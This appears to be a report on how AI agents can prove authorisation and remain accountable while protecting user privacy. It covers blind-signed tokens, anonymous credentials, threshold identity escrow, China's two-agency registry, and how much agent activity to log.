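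Whether a national registry is worth the privacy risk depends on what it would add to existing records. If an agent has a deployer, the deployer usually has an email address and a card number on file already, and a court can order it to disclose them. A registry would help the victim very little in such a case, but it would give the government one place to ask about everybody and hackers one place to attack. It would add most for victims of agents that people run themselves, because there may be no company to ask.

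## Can an agent prove it is authorised without being recognisable?

An airline that quotes a fare to agent-9f27 may want to know that somebody has allowed the agent to spend up to £180, but it doesn't need to know who. Flanagan wrote in December 2026 that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily learning who granted it. However, proof of authority can itself make the agent recognisable. If the agent shows the same signed permission to the airline and the pharmacy, the two companies can match the signatures as easily as they could match an identifier.

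Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on proofs that leave no such label. Their methods rely on an issuer, an organisation that approves people before they use a service. For agents, the issuer might be the deployer, a bank or a government.

### Signing a message without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for electronic cash. The issuer signs a message it can't read, and anyone can check the signature later.

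The example below uses RSA, a common signature method, with tiny numbers. The issuer publishes n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept. To sign a message, the issuer raises it to the power 7. To check a signature, anyone can raise it to the power 3 and see whether the result equals the message.

1. The user picks a message, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
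2. The user multiplies the message by 2³ and sends the issuer the result, 4 × 8 = 32.
3. The issuer signs 32. Since 32⁷ leaves a remainder of 32, it sends back 32.
4. The user divides by the blinding factor and gets 16.
5. A website that receives the message 4 and the signature 16 calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. The signature is valid.

Step 4 works because raising 2³ to the power 7 gives back 2, so the user can divide out the 2 and keep the signature on 4.

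Suppose the website later shows the issuer the pair (4, 16). The issuer's records contain only the number 32, which fits other messages equally well. A user with the message 7 and the blinding factor 20 would also have sent 32, and would have obtained the signature 28. For every message that shares no factor with 33, exactly one blinding factor produces 32. The issuer therefore can't match the signature to a user, even with its secret key and unlimited computing power.

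Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that d is 7 and forge any signature they like. Real keys are over 600 digits long to prevent this.

### Tokens for agents

Privacy Pass, an IETF-standardised protocol, uses blind signatures to create tokens for websites. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the web's traffic, wants something similar for agents. Its *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that when an attack comes from an AI platform, websites usually block the platform's addresses, which also shuts out honest users.

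With Privacy Pass, a user would log in to the platform and receive, say, 100 tokens an hour. Each token is a random number with a blind signature. The agent spends one token per request, and the website checks that the signature is valid and the number hasn't been used before. This limits each user to 100 requests an hour, although the website can't tell which requests came from the same user.

Cloudflare sees several drawbacks in these tokens. Issuing 1,000 of them takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic and, at the speeds Cloudflare measured, 2.7 seconds of the issuer's computing time. An agent can't safely reuse a token at a second website, because the two sites could compare numbers. A website that detects an attack can refuse the request but can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

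### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof that its holder has been approved for something, without revealing who the holder is. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system in which a user can show one credential any number of times without anyone being able to link the showings.

Such systems depend on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without giving away anything else. Suppose a user's secret is 7, and the matching public number is 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13. The user can prove knowledge of the secret in three messages:

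- The user picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
- The website replies with a random challenge, 5.
- The user sends 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 38 can be shortened to 5.

The website checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 9. In the user's last message, the random 3 hides the secret 7. The record of the exchange is also useless as proof to anyone else, because someone who doesn't know the secret could produce a similar one by choosing the challenge and the reply first and working out the opening number from them. The website can trust the proof only because it chose the challenge after the user had sent the 8.

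Many recent designs use BBS (Boneh-Boyen-Shacham) signatures, which let an issuer sign a list of facts at once. A deployer's list might give the user's country, confirm that the user is over 18, and set a spending limit of £180. The signature is a pair of numbers, A and e. *VeilFL* (2026), a design for people who train a shared AI model anonymously, notes that the holder must never show this pair, because it would be the same every time.

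In slightly simplified form, A = C^(1/(x+e)), where C combines all the facts and x is the issuer's secret. Each time the user shows the credential, they pick a new random number r and send two values, A^r and C^r / A^(re). The second value equals A^r raised to the power x, which a website can check with the issuer's public key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user built these values from a signed list that includes the £180 limit. Because r is random, A^r could have come from anybody's credential.

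Proving authorisation this way takes more computing than an ordinary signature, but the extra time matters little because the language model will usually take far longer to decide on its next step. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applied an older version, BBS+, to certificates that state what an agent may do. Producing a proof took about 14.7 milliseconds. Checking it took 13.8 milliseconds, roughly 142 times as long as the 0.097 needed to check an ordinary signature.

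### Limits and bans without names

Cloudflare examines two credentials that would fix some of the problems with tokens. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a user receives one credential and derives a limited number of single-use tokens from it, for example 1,000. The issuer takes 1.35 milliseconds to create the credential. The agent can use it at several websites without the websites being able to link the visits, and a website takes about 0.74 milliseconds to check each visit. However, a website still can't revoke the credential.

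Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. At each visit, the agent proves that the balance is high enough, and the website deducts an amount and returns an updated credential. If the request looks suspicious, the website can deduct more, or cut the agent off by returning nothing. This process takes the website about 1.8 milliseconds per visit. An agent can't make two visits at once with the same credential, because it has to wait for the updated one.

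A website using ACT has to judge an agent's behaviour during the visit, before it returns the updated credential. If it discovers on Tuesday that a visitor posted spam on Monday, it can't tell which of Tuesday's visitors has that credential.

An agent can use a different pseudonym at each website and still prove it is authorised. The user's credential contains a secret number s. To visit a website, the agent converts the site's name into a number, H, and presents H^s as its pseudonym, with a zero-knowledge proof that s is the number in a valid credential. The pseudonym is the same on every visit to that website, so the site can ban it at any time. H is different at another website, and the two pseudonyms look unrelated. Visits to the same site can still be linked, so a pharmacy could build up a history of one customer's orders.

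Personhood credentials are meant to stop banned users from returning with a new account and a credential that has a different secret. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, defines one as a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer. Combined with a separate pseudonym for each service, it would let a marketplace ban a cheat and all of that person's future agents without learning a name. Services in China's system can't do this themselves. The protection is weaker if a website accepts several issuers, since a person could enrol with each.

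*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the European Union's digital identity wallets to authorise agents without identifying their users. Every member state must offer its residents a wallet containing identification data unique to each person in that country. If websites checked the wallet directly, each would have to register with the authorities, and they could link a person's visits. Porcelli would instead have one registered issuer check the wallet and give the user a limited number of blind-signed tokens. An agent can spend these tokens, and the website learns only that some person vouches for the agent. Websites couldn't ban individual users under this version, because the tokens contain no pseudonym. Porcelli prefers a version that gives each user one pseudonym per site, but the necessary technology isn't ready to deploy.

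None of this stops people from renting out their credentials. Porcelli mentions that outsiders rented members' keys on Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human. A credential shows that a person agreed to vouch for an agent, but that person may know as little about the agent's activities as a stand-in in a real-name registry does.

### Designs for agents

PACT, the system outlined in Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), combines several of these ideas. A website where the user has a subscription or an account in good standing issues tokens, and the user's browser exchanges one for an ACT-style credential at another website. An agent could carry its user's credential, so that its bad behaviour would reduce the user's own access, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it. Mozilla says many details are unfinished and the design still needs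 a thorough privacy and security analysis.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an IETF draft, apply much the same method to agents and web crawlers themselves. A website can limit how many requests each agent makes and require that an issuer has vetted the agent. But they acknowledge that the website can't allow or refuse particular agents, or audit what any one of them did. It also becomes harder to notice patterns such as an agent trying out stolen passwords.

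When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs proof that its authority traces back to someone entitled to give it. *PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compresses the whole chain of permissions into one proof. Each step can only narrow what the next agent may do, and the service that receives the proof sees neither who was in the chain nor how long it was. The proof is 7.3 kilobytes and takes about 36 milliseconds to check, whether the chain has one step or sixteen. The parent and child links that Chan and colleagues propose would instead reveal the chain.

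Other prototypes for agents keep the user's instructions or permissions private but leave the agent recognisable. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes one that proves a particular request complies with a policy. The service sees a policy number, a time and a hash of the request, but not the private facts that make the request acceptable. It also sees the agent's identifier, which is the same everywhere because the prototype uses a fixed hash of the agent's secret. The hash of the request may also reveal something about the request, because the paper's definition adds nothing random to it. For example, someone who obtained the record could hash every London to Oslo flight that week and look for a match. The proof covers only the request, so it can't show that the agent then did what it had asked to do.

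By contrast, *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) registers each agent's identifier on a public blockchain, where any service can look it up. Registration costs less than a dollar and takes seconds. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the credential that authorises an agent contains the user's ID. The term "agent credential" can therefore mean anything from a blind token to a credential that identifies the user.

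The table shows which kinds of accountability the anonymous designs preserve.

| Design | Limits the number of requests | Lets a service ban a user | Leads to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed tokens, ARC | Yes | No | No |
| ACT, PACT | Yes | Only by withholding the updated credential during a visit | No |
| Credential with a pseudonym for each service | Yes | Yes, until the user gets a new credential | No |
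| Personhood credential with a pseudonym for each service | Yes | Yes, including the user's later agents | No |
| One proof for a chain of agents (PCC) | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |

A recall would still work if the credential also included the agent's model and version, which reveal little about the user. The main loss is in the last column. After a sale of fake concert tickets, the marketplace could ban the pseudonym, but the buyer couldn't learn from the credential whom to sue. Some credentials contain an encrypted name that a third party can decrypt, and the loss of privacy depends on who holds the key.

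When a deployer hosts the agent, there may be another way to trace the user, even though the credential hides them from the marketplace. The marketplace could send the deployer the text of the listing and the time it appeared, and the deployer could find the session in its own log.

### Who can still recognise the user?

A credential hides a user only among the people who could have shown the same facts. Each fact revealed makes that group smaller, as knowing where a person was at a given time would. Suppose an issuer has 20,000 users, and a website asks their agents to reveal a country and a spending limit. If 1 user in 50 lives in Norway and 1 in 20 of those has the same limit, about 20 people remain. If only one of them is online, the website has singled out the user, although it still needs another source to learn the user's name.

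Rescorla and Barnes point out that an issuer could also cheat by signing each user's credential with a different key, so the key that verifies a credential reveals its owner. One defence is to publish the keys so users can check that everyone has the same one. Timing can also identify users. If the issuer supplies a single token at 08:14:05 and a website receives one at 08:14:07, the two companies can guess that it is the same token. An agent can avoid this by collecting its tokens the day before.

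Mozilla considers a subtler leak, in which a token reveals who issued it. A token from a patients' forum would show that the user belongs to that forum. PACT therefore proves only that the token came from one of the issuers the website accepts. Because the website cannot tell which one, it must give all newcomers the same initial access, which in practice means only as much as the least reliable issuer's users deserve.

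For many errands, the service learns the user's name anyway. The pizza agent in Cloudflare's example needs a delivery address and a way to pay, such as a virtual card, and an airline needs the passenger's name. New payment systems for agents also tie the user's approval to the purchase. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records that approval as a signed mandate linked to the contents of the transaction, and Visa has a separate protocol for authenticating agents to sellers. Even if the agent used a different virtual card for each seller, the company that issued the cards could see every payment.

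The credential is more useful before the purchase. If an agent compares fares at twelve airlines and books with one, the other eleven don't need to know the user's name or that the same person asked about hotels near a hospital. The credential can keep this from them, provided that the requests themselves don't identify the user.

Every request also carries a network address. Porcelli concludes that in the Clear Human Web only Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers, hides it. An agent on a deployer's servers is harder to identify by its address because it shares the deployer's addresses with many other users. An agent on a home computer shows the website the household's own address.

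None of these credentials hides the user from the deployer. If the agent carries the user's credential and runs on the deployer's servers, the deployer may hold the secret s. It could then calculate the user's pseudonym at every website, or use the credential for itself. Keeping s on the user's phone and having the phone produce a separate proof for each errand would prevent both, but the deployer would still know what each errand was.

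### What if someone breaks the cryptography?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any of the schemes above. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

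A weakness in a scheme could let attackers forge credentials without letting them unmask users, or the reverse. In the toy RSA signature, somebody who factors 33 can create as many valid tokens as they like, but still can't tell whether the number 32 in the issuer's records became the token (4, 16) or (7, 28).

| Scheme | Could an attacker forge credentials? | Could an attacker unmask past users? |
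|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | Yes, by factoring the key | No, every blinded message fits every token |
| BBS credentials without pseudonyms | Yes, by working out the issuer's secret | No, the values shown are random |
| ACT | Yes, in a similar way | Probably not |
| ARC | Yes, in a similar way | Possibly, because its tokens all depend on one secret |
| Pseudonyms of the form H^s | Yes, in a similar way | Yes, by working out s |
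| PCC, post-quantum version | Only if its hash functions fail | Only if its hash functions fail |
| The zero-knowledge prototype with a fixed identifier | Yes, if its proof system fails | The agent is already recognisable |

Forgery would mainly harm accountability. An attacker with unlimited tokens could ignore every limit, and websites couldn't distinguish the forged tokens from real ones. The issuer might notice that websites had received more tokens than it had issued, but it couldn't identify the forged ones. It would have to change its key and issue new tokens to everyone. This would be expensive, but it would stop the forged tokens from being accepted, and honest users' past visits would stay private.

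The weakness in pseudonyms is harder to repair because it applies to old records. H^s is secure only if nobody can work out s from H and the pseudonym. Anyone who learned how could find s from one pseudonym in the airline's records, then calculate the same user's pseudonyms at the pharmacy and the flat-search site. Because the airline's records include the passenger's name, this would identify the user in the other two sites' records. Changing the key afterwards wouldn't protect logs that somebody had already copied. Deleting old logs before anyone copied them would help. Giving users a new secret from time to time would also help, but a banned user could then return with a clean record.

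Users could also lose their anonymity even if the credentials had no flaws. Agents encrypt their traffic to websites, but someone who recorded it might be able to read it later if the encryption were broken. The names, addresses and instructions in the traffic would identify many users directly.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Those standards cover encryption keys and ordinary signatures, so the move wouldn't by itself replace blind signatures or anonymous credentials. The post-quantum version of PCC gives some idea of how much data and computing time a replacement might need. Its proof is 157.9 kilobytes, about 21 times the size of the ordinary version's. Each handover from one agent to the next takes about a second to prepare, although a service can check the result in 3.8 milliseconds. Schemes built on newer mathematics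 can also turn out to be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the company's own AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

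## Can a user's identity be sealed until a court asks for it?

Anonymous credentials let a marketplace ban a dishonest seller, but they don't reveal the seller's identity to a cheated buyer who wants to sue. Since the early 1990s cryptographers have worked on a compromise called identity escrow, in which a service never sees the user's name but gets a guarantee that a third party can find it. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) calls this third party a trusted inspector, who can recover the user's identity from the record of a visit.

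### Openers and thresholds

In 1991 David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described group signatures. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf, and anybody can check that a member signed it, but only an opener with a special key can work out which one. If a deployer's 20,000 users formed a group, a marketplace would know that one of them was responsible for a listing for concert tickets. If the tickets turned out not to exist, the marketplace could ask the opener to identify the user from the signature.

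Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank coined the term "identity escrow" in 1998. In their version, the user gives the service a sealed identity and a proof that the escrow agent can unseal it. Without the proof, a fraudster could submit a sealed random number instead. The escrow agent needs to act only when someone wants to know the user's identity.

A single opener can be bribed or hacked, or can unseal identities out of curiosity. In a threshold scheme, n parties each hold a share of the opening key, and any k of them must cooperate to use it. Suppose the key is 6 and any two of three parties should be able to use it. Working modulo 11, whoever sets up the scheme takes the line 6 + 3x and gives the parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 1 and 4. Two points determine a line, so the first two parties can calculate its value at x = 0 as 2 × 9 − 1 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. One party alone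 learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through that party's point.

The parties can also open an identity without putting the key together. Suppose the user's identity code is 9, and the remaining arithmetic is modulo 23.

1. The scheme publishes 2⁶, which leaves 18.
2. The user's software picks a random number, 4, and attaches two values to the listing. One is 2⁴ = 16. The other is 9 × 18⁴, which leaves 13.
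3. The first party raises 16 to the power of its share, 9, and gets 8. The second raises 16 to the power 1 and gets 16.
4. The investigator calculates 8² ÷ 16, which is 4 (because 16 × 4 and 8² leave the same remainder). This equals 18⁴. Dividing 13 by 4 in the same way gives 9, the user's code.

The designer has to choose k and n carefully. In the table below, each party has a 10 per cent chance of complying with an improper request and a 10 per cent chance of being unable to answer a proper one. Both figures are invented.

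| Parties that must cooperate | An improper opening succeeds | A proper opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five parties to agree does better on both counts than requiring two of two. But the figures depend on the parties deciding independently, and five offices of the same ministry probably wouldn't.

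*VeilFL* splits the opening of an identity into two stages, each handled by a separate group of parties. The first group can open only a label, which shows whether several offences came from the same person. The second group can turn the label into an identity, and its honest members do so only after a set number of linked offences. However, the members count the offences themselves, and the design doesn't cover a group in which enough members are corrupt. Any threshold scheme has this limitation, because enough parties acting together can open an identity for a bad reason.

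Some designs try to replace that human judgement with a condition a program can check. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a scheme for reporting misconduct in which a majority of the escrow parties unseal an accuser's identity only when enough accusations match. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) replaces the opener with a blockchain program that carries out every request from the issuer and makes each opening auditable. This prevents secret openings, but nobody can turn down an improper request.

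### How the Chinese system works

He and colleagues describe a national system that relies on two government agencies each knowing half of the link between an agent and its user, rather than on an opening key.

One half belongs to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry. The service's rules, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect in July 2025 and let people obtain a network number that corresponds to their identity but doesn't show it. The other half belongs to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency.

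A person who wants to link an agent goes through these steps:

1. The person opens the State Information Center's app, which passes them to the police identity service for a check of their face and identity.
2. The police service sends back a confirmation that the person is real and a reference number, say R-7714. The number is the same whenever this person comes through the State Information Center, but any other organisation would receive a different one.
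3. The State Information Center gives the person a pseudonymous ID, without learning who they are.
4. The person installs a connector, a program supplied by the State Information Center, on the computer where the agent runs. The agent creates a signing key, and the State Information Center issues a credential tying that key to the person's ID.
5. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service learns that a verified person stands behind the agent and keeps the proof.

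Later agents need only the fourth step. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives each agent a public address that looks like an email address. Companies go through a business register instead of the police service.

| Holder | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police identity service | The person behind R-7714 | Which agents the person has |
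| State Information Center | Which agents belong to R-7714 | The person's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| Services | Which agent called, and when | The name, and the person's other agents |

To trace a fraudulent ticket seller, a legal authority gives the agent's identifier to the State Information Center and compels it to hand over the matching code, R-7714. It then compels the police service to identify the person behind that code, so only the legal authority ever has both the agent's identifier and the person's identity.

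### What the split protects

The system gives users strong protection against companies getting their names from the registry. Google could link Chatrie's pseudonym to his name because it held both, whereas a service in this system holds no name unless the user supplies one. Even subpoenas to every service the agent had visited wouldn't get the name out of the registry.

The split also limits the damage from a breach. Someone who copied the State Information Center's files would learn which agents belong to which pseudonyms, and someone who copied the police service's files would learn names and reference numbers but nothing about agents. A corrupt official at one agency would be limited in the same way, and anyone who forged a court order would have to fool both agencies.

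He and colleagues say that neither agency can identify a user on its own, but this seems too strong for the State Information Center, which files all of a user's agents under one reference number. Suppose one of those agents books a flight, and the airline records the agent's public identifier beside the passenger's name. If the State Information Center, or a thief with its files, obtains the airline's records, it can attach that name to all of the user's agents without the police service's help. He and colleagues concede that the State Information Center can build a pseudonymous profile of each person's agents. Giving every agent a separate reference number would prevent this, but it would make it harder to trace or cut off several agents at once.

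The police are in an even better position, because law-enforcement authorities are among the few bodies allowed to request a trace and the police's own ministry holds one half of the link. The State Information Center may therefore be the only outside body they have to compel.

### What its builders concede

He and colleagues acknowledge the system's limits. Both agencies belong to one state, which can identify anyone by compelling both to cooperate. Only law and official procedure restrain the state, so no technical control would block an improper order, or mass tracing if the law allowed it.

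The user isn't told about a trace. Neither agency could tell them, because one hands over a number and the other looks one up. Neither knows which agent has been connected to which person. Only the authority that requested the trace could notify the user. He et al. say this matches lawful access in most countries. In the United States, by comparison, an anonymous "John Doe" defendant may get notice before being identified.

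Nobody can audit a whole trace either. Each agency may log its own step, but He and colleagues argue that a body able to combine the two logs would hold both halves of the link, which the system is meant to prevent. They want an independent oversight body that could compare the logs under its own legal limits, but none exists yet.

This conflict seems smaller than they suggest, because an auditor doesn't need to know who was traced to find out whether the tracing was lawful. Each agency could give the auditor only the case number, the date and a scrambled form of the reference. If the courts had approved 400 traces in a year but the police service had looked up 950 reference numbers from the State Information Center, the auditor would know that something was wrong. Both agencies would need logs they couldn't secretly alter, but that is a much easier problem.

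The registry's power to cut off all of a person's agents has the same weakness as tracing, because the limit on its use is also procedural. The face check also excludes people the software fails to recognise, and He and colleagues note that face recognition fails some groups more often than others.

He and colleagues raise the combined objection a reader might make to their system, that it is "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They answer that the system is "defensible exactly where the tracing authority is credibly constrained, and nowhere else". They decline to say whether China meets this condition because they consider it a legal question outside their expertise. They also have an interest in the answer, since the paper's first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it.

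### Has it launched?

The paper says the system had been built and was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December there seemed to be no public report that it had opened, though it may have done so quietly or late.

Other Chinese schemes for identifying agents did open and are easy to mistake for this one. In July officials issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes under the national interconnection standards, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial of its own network for registering and verifying agents and invited developers to join, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

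CNNIC, which supplies the addresses in He and colleagues' system, also launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud that gives agents "digital passports". IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes it as relying on domain names, certificates and a tamper-resistant log of registrations. None of the three reports mentions the State Information Center or a link split between two agencies. The agent schemes that have publicly opened in China are for finding and verifying agents, and there is no sign yet that they protect users from companies in the same way.

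There are therefore no figures on how the divided link works in practice. He and his colleagues have promised to publish how many traces the authorities request, as an exact number or a range, but some of the figures are government data that they may not get permission to release. They also say that a count of zero wouldn't prove the system deters crime, since it might only mean that few people use it.

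### Wallets, states and thresholds

The paper compares three ways of deciding who can name a user. In the first, the user holds the proof of identity, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet, whose holder chooses what to disclose to each service. In the second, the state holds the link to the user's identity, as in China. In the third, k of n parties have to cooperate to open that link.

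| Situation | User-held wallet | State escrow | Threshold escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company wants the name | It gets what the user agrees to show | It gets nothing from the registry | It gets nothing without k parties |
| A thief robs one holder | No central link to steal | Half a link | One share, useless alone |
| A government compels every holder under its control | No built-in way to trace | It can name the user | It can name the user if it controls k parties |
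| A fraudster refuses to cooperate | No built-in way to trace | The trace still works | The trace works if k parties respond |

The wallet is the weakest of the three for tracing fraudsters, because they can choose to disclose nothing. He and colleagues also doubt that people could approve disclosures one by one for an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

He and colleagues also criticise the wallet's privacy. European law forbids the bodies that issue wallet credentials from tracking how people use them, but the formats now planned carry a signature that stays the same each time the user shows a given credential. An issuer that saw a service's records could recognise its own signature and tell whose credential it was. Issuing credentials in batches and using each one once would stop services from matching signatures with one another, but the issuer could still recognise them all. BBS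 signatures would remove this weakness. He and colleagues are right that the technology does not currently enforce all the privacy that the law guarantees, though their own system also falls short of the privacy it is meant to provide.

They accept that the threshold model resists abuse best of the three, because an official with a forged order, or even a genuine one, can't identify a user without the cooperation of k parties. Their objections are practical. Somebody would have to manage key shares across many institutions for a whole country, replace lost ones, and make sure enough holders were available for proper requests. The state would probably appoint the holders anyway. They also inherited their split from the police identity service, which already returned reference numbers to other organisations, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service.

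A weaker argument is that compelling two agencies leaves a paper trail, while a purely cryptographic scheme may not. Holders of key shares can also keep records, and a scheme could require them to publish each request.

State escrow has an advantage that the paper doesn't claim for it, because the Chinese services store no encrypted names that an attacker could decrypt. In many threshold designs, every service stores the user's identity in encrypted form, so anyone who broke the encryption could open every stored identity without asking any of the parties. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December make this risk harder to dismiss. A threshold scheme could also keep encrypted identities off the services by storing them with the escrow parties, but those parties would then be a more attractive target.

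He and colleagues choose between the models by asking whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to users. They favour state escrow if the threat is companies, because it hides names from them, and user-held wallets if it is the state. Their preference can change when an agent's actions have serious legal consequences, because victims then need somebody to hold responsible. It also changes when courts don't restrain the tracing authority. He and colleagues say a country in that position shouldn't deploy escrow at all, however badly its companies behave.

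The last condition is the most useful part of the rule because it can disqualify a system. Neither answer to the main question leads to the threshold model, although He and colleagues agree that this model resists abuse best. The question also treats everyone in a country as if they faced the same threat. A person whose agent orders groceries may have more to fear from data brokers, while a journalist in the same city has more to fear from the police, and a national registry treats them alike. Linking an agent is voluntary in China for now, so the journalist can stay out, but only by giving up services that require linking.

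The rule also implies that a country with independent courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets its own legal standards. He and colleagues predict that agents will find it hard to deal with one another across such borders, because someone harmed by a seller abroad would have no way to find out who the seller is. They treat this prediction as a test of their theory, which future agreements between governments could confirm or refute.

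### The case against built-in access

Engineers have argued for more than thirty years over similar schemes, mostly for encrypted messages. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key in escrow. Two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and part of the Treasury, would each hold half of every key, and investigators would need both halves. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow and still use the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave it up within a few years.

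Harold Abelson and ten other specialists set out the general objection in 1997, in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. An enlarged group repeated it in *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, when governments were again asking for access to encrypted messages. They argued that whoever can provide access becomes a target for attackers, that the extra systems create new flaws, and that other governments will demand the same access.

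Part of this objection is weaker when the sealed item is a name. Someone who stole the Clipper keys could have listened to Clipper users' calls, while someone who stole both halves of the Chinese link would learn who owns which agent but not what the agents said. The registry also doesn't have to weaken encryption between agents and services. The objection still matters, though, because a name can be enough to get a dissident arrested.

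He and colleagues reply that there is no single database or key to steal, and they consider the problem of an attractive target answered. Their design improves on one registry holding everything, but the idea isn't new, since Clipper also divided its keys between two agencies of one government. The reply also covers only theft from the agencies themselves. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister, by taking over the interception functions built into Vodafone's network for lawful use. An attacker who controlled the office that collects the two halves could likewise have the agencies deliver names until someone noticed, and the lack of a joint audit would make the attack harder to notice.

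He and colleagues claim only a partial answer to the problem of complexity, because their system relies on a division between institutions rather than new cryptography. Even a partial answer seems too much to claim, since every user has to run a state-supplied connector next to their agent, and a flaw in it could expose a very large number of computers at once. They describe precautions against attackers who hijack the linking process, but the system is closed, so outsiders can't inspect it.

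The 2015 group also pointed out that good security practice is to delete sensitive keys as soon as possible, while access for investigators requires somebody to keep them. Identity escrow has the same problem, because the two agencies must keep their halves for as long as anyone might need a trace, just as Korean websites had to keep their records of identity checks. A time limit on the link would reduce the risk and work equally well with a threshold scheme.

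He and colleagues don't claim to have answered the objection about precedent. Once a state can trace any agent to its user, it can change the law to allow tracing for lesser offences. It may not even need to change the law. Singapore's police, for example, could demand contact-tracing data under the existing criminal law. The state could also extend registration itself. He and colleagues write that if China made it compulsory to link agents, people would have to reassess from scratch whether the system is justified.

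## How much needs to be logged, about which agents, and for how long?

Sealing a user's name does little to protect their privacy if the agent's log is detailed enough to identify them without it. The effect of any accountability scheme on privacy therefore also depends on how much the log contains, how long it is kept, who holds it and who may search it.

### Detail

He et al. use the term "accountability surface" for the set, possibly empty, of an agent's actions that leave a verified record tied to that agent. With a per-session surface, the agent proves its identity once, when it connects to a service. With a per-call surface, it proves its identity for every request that needs accountability. With a per-message surface, it also signs each message it sends during the session.

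Checking credentials more often ties more actions to the agent, but it also lets each service link more of those actions together. A service that checks on every call, as in the Chinese system, can turn away a revoked agent at its next request, while one that checks only at the start of a session may have to wait for the session to end.

The surface determines which actions can be traced to an agent, but someone must still decide how much to record about each. Chan and colleagues suggest that a log could hold brief summaries, a sample of actions, or everything, including the agent's reasoning and its changes to its own memory. Koon (2026) points out in *Trust by design* that the more independently an agent acts, the harder it is to reconstruct why it did something. This supports logging the agent's reasoning, which METR's investigators needed to explain the attack on Hugging Face.

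The table shows what these choices mean for one agent, assumed to make 20 calls a day in four sessions of five, with four messages per call. All the records carry the same pseudonym. Session records contain the service and the times, call records add the arguments and results, and message records add the full text, including the user's instructions.

| Detail | Linked records, 30-day retention | Linked records, 180-day retention | What the log can't settle |
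|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Whether this agent was involved at all |
| Per session | 120 | 720 | What the agent asked each service to do |
| Per call | 600 | 3,600 | Whether the agent misread its instructions or a seller misled it |
| Per message | 2,400 | 14,400 | Anything the agent did outside the logged channels |

An intruder who copies the per-call log gets six times as many records under the longer rule. Even a 30-day limit leaves 600 records, far more than the four points that were enough to single out most phone users. The shorter limit therefore won't stop a determined attacker from working out whose log it is, but it does reduce how much the attacker then learns about the user's life.

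Shorter retention also makes the log less useful to people who know only a little about the user. Suppose an ex-partner remembers four errands that the agent ran on random days in the past year. The chance that at least two of them are still in the log is about 4 per cent if records are kept for 30 days and 68 per cent if they are kept for 180.

Changing the label every session would break the 3,600 calls into 720 groups of five for an intruder who doesn't also get the account table. Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays unnoticed. Someone who copies the log, then copies each new day's records for five months, ends up with 180 days of records even if the deployer deletes everything after 30 days.

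### Retention

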